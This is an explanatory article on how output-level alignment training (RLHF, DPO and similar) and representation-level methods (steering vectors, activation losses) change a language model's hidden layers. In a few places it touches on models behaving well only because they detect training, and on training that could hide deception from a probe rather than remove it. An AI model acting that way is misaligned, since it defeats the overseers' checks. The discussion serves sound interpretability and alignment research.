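# Output-level training and representation-level alignment: how far they differ

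## What do output-level and representation-level training mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. They then train it to follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. This second stage is called alignment. Most alignment methods use output-level training, which scores the text the model produces, or the probabilities it gives to possible words, and adjusts the network to improve the score. A smaller group uses representation-level training, which works on the activations, the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input. Much of the literature presents the two kinds of training as opposites.

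### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer receives a prompt, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately.

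Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

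After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The probabilities and the text drawn from them are the outputs, and everything computed before them is internal.

The internal part can contain steps that never appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the Dallas prompt through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activations associated with Dallas led to activations associated with Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas activations with California ones, identified from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore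 depended on the Texas activations, even though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The two-step route is only part of the explanation, because a shortcut ran alongside it. The researchers also got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How training changes the network

What each layer computes depends on its weights. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while weights stay fixed until someone trains the network. Training needs a loss, a number that it tries to lower. For next-word prediction the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single token is

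loss = −log p(correct token)

If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that has already had its long initial training.

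Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way that has become standard. They freeze each original weight matrix W and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

Training updates only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B and A of width 8 have 65,536 trainable numbers in total, instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. LoRA limits which numbers can change but works with any loss, and researchers use it for both output-level and representation-level training.

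Two further tools work directly on activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations at one layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers because they took readings without influencing the network. Probes can also test whether a language model's middle layers distinguish true statements from false ones. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

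A steering vector changes a model's activations but not its weights. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other shows its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter attached, subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding a positive or negative multiple of the resulting direction to the residual stream as the model writes strengthens or weakens the behaviour. When asked about eating only dessert for all meals, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, called this a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted.

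### The two families

Standard forms of output-level training include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good responses, and the model learns to predict them token by token. RLHF trains the model on judgments of whole responses. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF shows the model which of several responses is better, while supervised fine-tuning only gives it a response to copy.

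Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that later work built on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next they asked human labelers to rank responses, and trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which response people would prefer. Finally they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the trained model's word probabilities close to those it started with.

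*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) does without the reward model and reinforcement learning. Its loss falls as the model makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards the model when a checker confirms its answer, as in mathematics. In all of these methods, the loss or reward depends only on the model's output probabilities or text, not on its internal representations.

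Representation-level training either uses a loss computed from hidden activations or intervenes on the activations while the model trains. For example, researchers might add a steering vector during training to discourage the model from learning that direction, or disturb the activations and train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Steering a finished model, as with the dessert question, involves no training, but it usually appears under the same heading because it rests on the same idea. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, use the broader term representation engineering for any technique that manipulates a model's representations to control its behaviour, whether through the activations or the weights.

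A pair of methods that share their data makes the contrast easy to see. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to ignore misleading cues. Give a model the question "What is 2 + 2?" with the options 4 and 5, and then the same question with a remark that a math expert usually picks 5. The output-level method records the model's answer to the clean question and fine-tunes the model to produce that answer to the version with the remark. The representation-level method records the residual stream on the clean question and trains the model to reproduce it on the other version, with the loss

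‖activations with the remark − activations without it‖²

averaged over layers and over the tokens that end both prompts. The answer itself never enters this second loss.

### Why researchers draw the line

Irpan and colleagues express the common intuition that training on tokens teaches a model what to "say", and training on activations teaches it what to "think". "Think" is a metaphor, but it reflects a concrete worry that a model may give good outputs for bad reasons. It could answer "Austin" from a memorised phrase and fail on a less familiar city, or decline a harmful request because of a surface feature that an attacker can remove. More troubling, a model may behave well because it detects that it is in training. Graders who see only the text would give full marks in all these cases. Models with equal scores can also differ internally, as *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational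 Convergence* (2026) found in networks that matched on accuracy.

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) use this contrast to divide the field into "behavioral" approaches, which look only at inputs and outputs, and "representational" approaches, which examine a model's inner workings. They say behavioral methods measure what users care about and work on closed commercial models, but may miss deception and can fail on inputs unlike those in the training or test set. Representational methods can catch misalignment that doesn't show in outputs, but they require access to the model's internals, mostly detect concepts that researchers already know to look for, and may track concepts with little bearing on how the model performs. Reis and La Cava want developers to combine the two.

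Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, similarly divide techniques into representation engineering and learning from feedback. They write that the results of feedback training look more like "a shallow behavioral gloss" than something to trust when the stakes rise, because tiny amounts of further fine-tuning can overwrite them. To turn this criticism of output-level training into an argument for representation-level training, one would need evidence that changes made through the activations last longer under the same fine-tuning.

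### Two facts that blur the line

Training on outputs also changes a model's internal representations. The loss is computed from the model's output, but training adjusts weights throughout the network. Alain and Bengio observed that the cross-entropy loss directly constrains only the last layer, and that any structure the earlier layers acquire is a by-product. In language models, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning shifted several of the internal directions that represent alignment-related concepts.

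Representation-level methods also rely on outputs. In one approach that Wehner and colleagues describe, researchers optimise a steering vector to make the desired responses more likely, so they are effectively minimising a loss on outputs. Panickssery and colleagues computed their vectors by simple subtraction, but they still chose the layer at which to add them by checking where the model's answers changed most.

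### What the distinction might mark

If output-level training also changes a model's internal representations, and representation-level methods also use its outputs, then the distinction between training what a model says and training what it thinks doesn't fully explain how the two approaches differ. Five narrower differences may still separate them.

The plainest meaning concerns loss placement, which is the point in the network where the loss is applied. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats loss placement as one setting in a general recipe, where the loss compares some quantity f across two versions of a prompt. The method is output-level if f is the output probabilities and representation-level if f is the residual stream. The prompts, the model and the trainable weights can be the same in both cases. Loss placement is easy to verify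 from the training code, but by itself it doesn't predict anything about how the trained model will behave.

Locality is how far a change is confined to particular layers, weights or directions. An internal loss need not make a change local, though people tend to assume it does. One method that Gautam and colleagues test computes its loss from the MLP activations at every layer but trains only LoRA additions to the attention matrices. Training LoRA on a single layer with an ordinary output loss would confine the weight changes more tightly. A steering vector is added at one layer, but it alters the stream that every later layer receives.

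Robustness is how far a trained behaviour holds on inputs unlike those used in training. A model that learned to ignore the math expert's remark might still give way to a user who claims to be a doctor, or to a request wrapped in a role-play. Stability is whether the behaviour survives further fine-tuning, either for a harmless purpose or to undo the safeguards. A behaviour could be robust but unstable, holding against all adversarial prompts but disappearing after a few hours of fine-tuning. Both are properties of the trained model, and only experiments can establish whether either is related to where the loss is applied.

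The last candidate concerns which measurements stay independent of training. Alain and Bengio's probes were informative because the network had never been trained against them. Suppose developers include a deception probe's reading in the loss. Training can then lower the loss by removing the deception or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it, and the reading falls in both cases. Output-level training has a similar weakness, since a model trained on graders' scores may learn to please the graders, but a probe not used in training can still serve as a separate check.

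## How does a loss on outputs change the hidden layers?

A loss on outputs changes the hidden layers through the chain rule of calculus, which expresses an early weight's effect on the loss as a product of the effects at each step in between.

### The chain rule in a layered network

A network with L layers computes

h₁ = f₁(x, W₁), h₂ = f₂(h₁, W₂), …, y = f_L(h_{L−1}, W_L)

Here x is the input, each h is a layer's activations, each W is a layer's weights, and y is the output. The loss ℓ depends on the network only through y. A small change to the weights W_k changes h_k, which changes h_{k+1}, and so on up to y. Multiplying the rates of change along this path gives the gradient for layer k:

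∂ℓ/∂W_k = ∂ℓ/∂y · ∂y/∂h_{L−1} · … · ∂h_{k+1}/∂h_k · ∂h_k/∂W_k

The first factor is how fast the loss changes with the output. The middle factors are how fast each later layer changes with the layer below it, and the last is how fast h_k changes with its own weights. In a real network, every factor is a matrix. Software multiplies them starting from the output end, which is why the procedure is called backpropagation, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers.

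Only the first factor depends directly on the choice of loss. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, call it the output derivative, and write the gradient as the output derivative times the derivative of the model's output with respect to its weights. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO have different output derivatives but backpropagate them through the layers in the same way. Reinforcement learning also uses backpropagation. A reward on finished text has no derivative, so standard algorithms backpropagate the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability, and raise or lower that log-probability according to the reward.

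In a transformer, gradients have an unusually direct route to the early layers because each layer adds its result to the residual stream, h_k = h_{k−1} + g_k(h_{k−1}). Its factor in the chain-rule product is therefore I + ∂g_k/∂h_{k−1}, where I is the identity matrix. The identity term passes the gradient back undiminished even if the layer's own derivative is small. Attention also carries gradients between token positions. A loss computed only on the answer tokens still sends gradients to the activations at the prompt tokens, because the answer positions take information from them.

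### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden value has two weights:

h = w₁ · x
y = w₂ · h

Let x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so that h = 1 and y = 2. The target is 3 and the loss is ½(y − 3)². The output derivative is y − 3 = −1, and the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂w₂ = (y − 3) · h = −1
∂ℓ/∂w₁ = (y − 3) · w₂ · x = −2

With a step size of 0.1, training subtracts 0.1 times each gradient from its weight, giving w₂ = 2.1 and w₁ = 1.2. The hidden value h rises from 1 to 1.2, although it does not appear in the loss, and the output rises from 2 to 2.52. Most of the increase in the output comes through the hidden value. Changing w₁ alone would add 0.4 to the output, and changing w₂ alone would add 0.1. The remaining 0.02 is the product of the two changes, 0.2 × 0.1.

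Two variations start from the same weights. In one, only w₂ is trainable. In the other, the loss is ½(h − 1.5)², which depends only on the hidden value.

| One training step | w₁ | w₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Output loss, both weights trainable | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.52 |
| Output loss, only w₂ trainable | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Hidden loss, both weights trainable | 1.05 | 2 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

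The last two rows end with the same output but different hidden values, so in principle a model's outputs do not determine its hidden values.

### Which weights receive a gradient

The hidden loss did not change w₂, even though w₂ was trainable. In general, a loss computed from h_k has zero gradient for every weight after layer k, because the network computes h_k before it uses those weights. A loss on outputs comes after every layer, so it can send a gradient to every trainable layer.

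The later layers still produce different activations after training with a hidden loss, because their inputs have changed. If researchers compute a loss at layer 10 of a 32-layer model, layers 11 to 32 keep their old weights and must process new activations. The loss doesn't ensure that this produces better answers. If w₂ had been −2 in the small network, the hidden loss would still have moved h to 1.05, and the output would have gone from −2 to −2.1, further from the target of 3. The output loss would have pushed h down instead, because the gradient for w₁ includes w₂ as a factor and so depends on how the next layer uses the hidden value.

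However, a representation-level loss can cover every layer of the network. Irpan and colleagues average the loss over the layers, so each layer's weights receive gradients from the activations at that layer and all later ones. Only the final conversion to probabilities receives no gradient. In both kinds of training, how far the gradient reaches also depends on which weights are trainable.

### Weight updates as activation shifts

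Changing a layer's weights can have the same effect as changing its activations. If a linear layer computes Wh, adding ΔW to its weights gives Wh + ΔW·h, the same result as keeping W and adding the vector ΔW·h to the layer's output. In the small network, raising w₁ from 1 to 1.2 adds 0.2 to h when x = 1 and 0.4 when x = 2, so adding a fixed 0.2 to h matches the weight change only when x = 1. A weight update therefore shifts activations by an amount that depends on the input, unlike a standard steering vector, which is the same for every input.

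Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, examine how far this equivalence extends in a transformer's MLP. In most current models the MLP is a gated linear unit, which computes

GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The matrices W_g and W_u project the activations to a wider layer, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The down-projection W_d brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. Adila and colleagues compare a small shift Δh in the input with small changes to the three matrices, and drop all products of small terms, like the 0.02 above. Writing s for φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h), the two expansions are

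steering: ΔGLU ≈ W_d [ s ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ]

fine-tuning: ΔGLU ≈ W_d [ s ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d m

The bracketed parts have the same form, and they are equal if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. A single Δh would have to satisfy both equations, and it has fewer entries than either equation has rows, so an exact match isn't guaranteed. Changing the down-projection weights also adds the term ΔW_d m, which has no counterpart when the shift comes before the MLP. A shift added after the MLP can supply that term.

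Steering the MLP's output still leaves out the attention layer's contribution and what the residual stream already held. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole block (an attention layer, an MLP and the stream they add to). Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole block, at every layer. Two thin matrices, trained with ordinary fine-tuning objectives on the model's outputs, compute the shift from the current activations, so it can vary with the input.

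On six benchmarks covering commonsense reasoning, mathematics and long inputs, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average while training about 0.04% as many parameters. With Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model tested, it averaged 0.2 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA was 2.2 points below with eleven times as many trainable parameters, and ReFT, an earlier method that also learns its interventions, was 6.5 points below with the same number as this method. LoRA did better than this method on Qwen 3 4B, where it slightly exceeded full fine-tuning. The method also worked with reinforcement learning, raising a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 10.2% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

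Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods can learn the same functions, and Adila and colleagues prove that for a single block they cannot. Take a block that computes x + F(x), where F stands for the MLP's hidden features. Fine-tuning the weights that follow F gives x + αF(x), which leaves the x term fixed. Steering after the block gives β(x + F(x)), which scales both terms together. Suppose that F is the ReLU function, which returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

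| Function | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original: x + F(x) | −1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuned: x + 3F(x) | −1 | 4 |
| Steered: 3(x + F(x)) | −3 | 6 |
| Both: 3x + F(x) | −3 | 4 |

Fine-tuning can't change the value at −1, where F is zero, and steering can't change the ratio between the two values. Together they can produce almost any combination of x and F(x).

The proof keeps F fixed, but real fine-tuning usually changes the weights inside F as well, which limits how far the proof applies to whole models. Two ReLU units can reproduce x, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so fine-tuning could use them to rescale the x term after all. The equivalence is also limited, since Adila and colleagues note that their expansions are local and may fail when the changes are large.

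They also trained LoRA and steering together. With a single shared loss, the two learned nearly the same directions, and combining them added little. This follows from the chain rule, since both sets of parameters receive gradients from the same output error early in training. Forcing LoRA and steering to learn orthogonal directions helped in some cases. On the mathematics problems, Gemma 3 1B scored 24.4% with this constraint, against 22.6% for LoRA alone and 21.6% for steering alone. Llama 3.2 1B scored 31.1% with it, slightly below the 31.8% for LoRA alone.

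### When the hidden layers stay the same

An update from an output loss can leave some of a model's representations unchanged, most clearly when the lower layers are frozen. On a given text, all activations below the lowest trainable layer stay exactly the same. Activations in frozen layers above it can still change, because those layers receive changed inputs.

Training only the final layer doesn't change any hidden activations, as in the row of the first table where h stayed at 1. In a language model, this would mean training only the unembedding matrix. The model's probabilities would change, but its activations on a given text would not. During generation, the activations would differ only after the model produced a different word and took it as input. If a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, training the unembedding also changes the embedding, so activations can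 change even on the same text.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that full fine-tuning can distort features learned in pretraining and harm performance on new data, but that a method that prevents this distortion can't learn tasks that need new or substantially modified features. One compromise is to train the last layer first and then the whole network.

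A layer with trainable weights can still get a zero gradient, because a single zero factor in the chain makes the whole product zero. If w₂ were 0 in the small network, w₁ would receive no gradient. LoRA's update is BA and B starts at zero, so at the first step A gets no gradient and only B changes. From the second step, both change. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, describe a more lasting case, a network of ReLU units in which very large training steps have pushed every unit into the region where it returns zero. The output is then zero for every input, and further gradient steps have no effect. In reinforcement learning methods that compare several responses to the same prompt, the responses contribute no gradient if their rewards are all equal.

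### Lazy training in very wide networks

A subtler exception arises when every layer receives a gradient and the output improves, but each hidden feature barely moves. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They compare a model with its linearisation, the straight-line approximation around its initial weights w₀:

model(w) ≈ model(w₀) + (derivative at w₀) · (w − w₀)

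In the two-weight network, the linearisation predicts an output of 2.5 after one step, and the true value is 2.52. All models stay close to their linearisation at the start of training. Training is called lazy when the model stays close until the end. In lazy training, the derivatives hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model built on fixed features.

Chizat and colleagues trace laziness to the scale of the model's output. If the initial output is near zero, multiplying the output by a large number α lets tiny weight changes reach the target. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the gap between the model and its linearisation both shrink in proportion to 1/α. Almost any model trained by gradients can become lazy in this way.

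Great width can have the same effect without anyone choosing an α. Yang and Hu analyse a common scaling in which a hidden layer has n units, each with an output weight of about 1/√n. With 10,000 units, the output weights are about 0.01 in size. If each unit's activation shifts by 0.01 in the direction that its weight favours, the output changes by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The output has moved by a full unit, while each activation, typically around 1 in size, has moved by one hundredth. As the width grows, each activation's movement shrinks towards zero. Yang and Hu call this the kernel limit, after the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another and which stays constant in this limit. With a different scaling, the change in the hidden features does not shrink with width, and the network learns features. Yang and Hu prove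 that, within a broad family of scalings, every infinitely wide network that trains stably and learns anything is in exactly one of these two regimes.

Whether the representation "barely moves" in the lazy regime depends on how one measures it. The activation vector in the example has a length of about 100 and the shift has a length of 1, so a comparison of whole vectors would find a change of 1%. But all the small shifts line up in one direction. The original activations typically have a component of about 1 along any given direction, so a probe aimed at this one would register the change of about 1 as a large difference. In a related result, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features through correlations between data points and shows that they evolve even in the lazy regime. Lazy training is therefore an exception to the claim that output losses substantially reshape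 individual features, but not to the weaker claim that they change activations.

Several results suggest that lazy training doesn't explain the success of practical networks. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse as they became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Yang and Hu plotted trained word embeddings for American cities and states. The positions were essentially random in the kernel limit, while networks that learned features separated cities from states. They also proved that pretraining in the kernel limit gives no advantage when researchers replace the output layer and train the network on a new task.

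Language models benefit from pretraining, so their pretraining can't be lazy in this sense. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this, reporting from direct measurements that weights and hidden states had moved far from their initial values after 5,000 steps. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that ordinary networks don't behave as they would in the kernel limit because their width is finite and their training steps are larger than the theory allows.

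### Which regime are fine-tuned language models in?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has useful features, so it could be lazy even though pretraining was not. Whether it is lazy seems to depend on the task and the training settings, though most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They presented each task as a blank to fill in, such as "It was [great/terrible]" after a film review. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, meaning that the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the kernel stayed roughly constant. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand. Kernel behaviour was most common when the prompt made the task resemble pretraining, and it was absent in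 a question-classification task whose prompt was just a colon. On a news-classification task the kernel method did well, but the most accurate run with Adam, a widely used training algorithm, used a larger step size that took the model out of the kernel regime.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from larger models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They tracked the kernel while training Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with LoRA on financial sentiment analysis. The kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. However, by their theorem, at a similarity of 0.99 the error from treating the kernel as fixed can still reach about 14% of the upper bound on the update. A stable kernel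 is also indirect evidence about representations, because the kernel consists of products of the output's gradients with respect to the weights and does not measure how much the hidden activations have moved.

Developers can make fine-tuning lazier by penalising the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, again using LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On a sentiment task, compared with no penalty, a fairly strong one reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34 and the gap between the model and its linearisation from 2.79 to 2.30. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.6% to 91.2%, but a penalty five times stronger lowered it to 89.3%. The KL penalty common in RLHF doesn't directly limit how far the weights move, because it constrains only the output probabilities.

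Choices made before pretraining, such as the scale of the initial weights, may also affect how fine-tuning changes the hidden layers. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives four regimes for a simplified network, which differ in whether fine-tuning learns features and whether it depends on pretraining. When the initial weights are smaller in the earlier layers than in the later ones, the network can reuse and refine its pretrained features. The same settings affected performance in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but Anguita and colleagues did not test large language models.

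The most direct evidence on hidden activations comes from Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They identified the main directions of variation in the residual stream before and after training and measured the angle between the two sets. Among models with the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further. Models trained with high learning rates also lost more general ability, as measured by six unrelated tests.

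Rofin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at individual steps early in training. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss. Many small steps can therefore reach a given loss with less rotation than a few large ones. Rofin and colleagues call the low-rate runs lazy, though the residual stream still rotated in those runs, but less. Two developers could therefore use the same model, data and output loss, stop at the same loss value, and still change the hidden layers by different amounts.

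## What changes inside a model trained only on its outputs, and where?

An output loss changes the hidden layers by different amounts in different cases, so researchers have to measure the change by running the same text through a model before and after training and comparing the activations. Andrew Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 for DPO training to reduce toxicity. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as toxic features becoming harder to read from the early layers and shifting to later ones. It also extends the comparison to six training methods.

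### Six ways of training on preferences

Sinha and colleagues started from three small open models that already followed instructions, and trained each on UltraFeedback, a dataset of better and worse responses. All six methods compute their loss or reward from the model's outputs:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.
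- DPO learns directly from pairs of responses, measuring each probability against a frozen copy of the model.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization) does the same without the frozen copy.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs.

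Every run trained LoRA additions to the attention matrices only, so the methods did not differ in which weights could change.

The first tool was a probe. For each pair of responses, the researchers took the residual stream at the final token of both and subtracted one vector from the other. The probe had to tell "preferred minus rejected" from "rejected minus preferred", a task on which guessing scores 50%. Its accuracy at the best layer was:

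| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | SmolLM3 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.4% | 76.6% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 76.6% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 76.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 76.7% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 76.9% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 81.8% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 92.2% | 97.0% |

PPO and SimPO left the preference signal about as easy to read as before. GRPO and KTO made it easier to read in all three models, while DPO and ORPO made it harder to read in two of them. These differences hardly show in the quality of the answers. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten by another language model, Llama scored 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.31 after KTO. The exception is ORPO, which damaged Llama enough to lower its score to 2.12.

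Factors other than the loss may explain some of the differences. ORPO ran at ten times DPO's learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates rotate the residual stream further. KTO used its own variant of the dataset, and the probe examples came from the matching variant, so some of KTO's lead could come from easier examples. GRPO and PPO shared a variant, so data is less likely to explain the gap between them.

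A probe finds only the property that a researcher trains it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for discovering what else the activations contain. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the numbers a are zero for any given token. Each direction d is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts on which its a is large. Sinha and colleagues built dictionaries of 4,096 features, with about 64 active per token, and tracked one prominent feature in each model. ORPO weakened it sharply in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. One feature per model is weak evidence about how a method affects preferences in general.

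A crosscoder extends the idea to two models at once. It learns one shared dictionary in which every feature has two directions, d_before for the original model and d_after for the trained one. Their relative length,

‖d_after‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_after‖),

is 0.5 if the feature is equally strong in both models and close to 0 or 1 if only one of them has it. The angle between the two directions measures how far training has rotated the feature. Most features survived all six methods. DPO rotated more of the shared ones and ORPO weakened many, which Sinha and colleagues offer as the reason why the probes did worse on those models. I­t is the least secure part of the study, because roughly 95% of the crosscoders' features had stopped activating by the end of training. Four of the six Llama crosscoders also fell short of the accuracy that the researchers themselves required, two of them only narrowly.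 They describe the whole analysis as diagnostic and not causal, since they never altered a feature to see whether behaviour would follow.

### Do behaviour and representations move together?

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* measures changes in both the outputs and the internal representations of the same models. The researchers trained four open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. None of this training was about alignment. They then tested 15 alignment-related properties, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy and power-seeking.

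Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by 4.96 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning moved them by 1.53. The shifts from supervised fine-tuning were about as often improvements as they were losses. For seven of the properties the researchers also looked inside. They collected activations on examples that showed a behaviour and on examples that showed its opposite, averaged each group, and calculated

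(distance between the two averages after training) / (distance before training)

A ratio below 1 means the model separates the two kinds of example less clearly than it used to. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the ratio below 1 for several concepts, including refusal, while reinforcement learning mostly left it near 1. Across the trained models and checkpoints, changes in this distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value.

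A KL penalty on the outputs also limited how much the representations changed. As the researchers strengthened it during supervised fine-tuning, the average change in behaviour across two models fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points. In one model, the ratio for refusal recovered from 0.87 to 0.92. The reinforcement learning runs were kept close to the original model in a similar way, which may partly explain why they drifted less.

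The two measurements did not always move together. Sycophancy scores drifted early in supervised fine-tuning and then moved partway back toward their starting values, while the activations kept moving away from theirs. The correlations could also arise because some runs train further than others, which would change both behaviour and activations more in those runs even if neither causes the other.

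### Traces on unrelated text

The test texts so far have been related to the property under study. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in activations on text unrelated to the training. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the samples.

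The resulting vectors contained information about the training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers translated its difference vector into words, the top candidates included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a model's vector back to its activations during an ordinary chat made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

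Minder and colleagues then tested the difference vector's causal effect. While the fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced the component of its activation along the vector with the corresponding component from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three models, and the third had changed too much overall for its result to be interpreted clearly. The vector therefore helped with the training task but made predictions somewhat worse elsewhere. This is what one would expect of overfitting, since an output loss rewards a constant bias toward cake-related text if every training document is about cakes.

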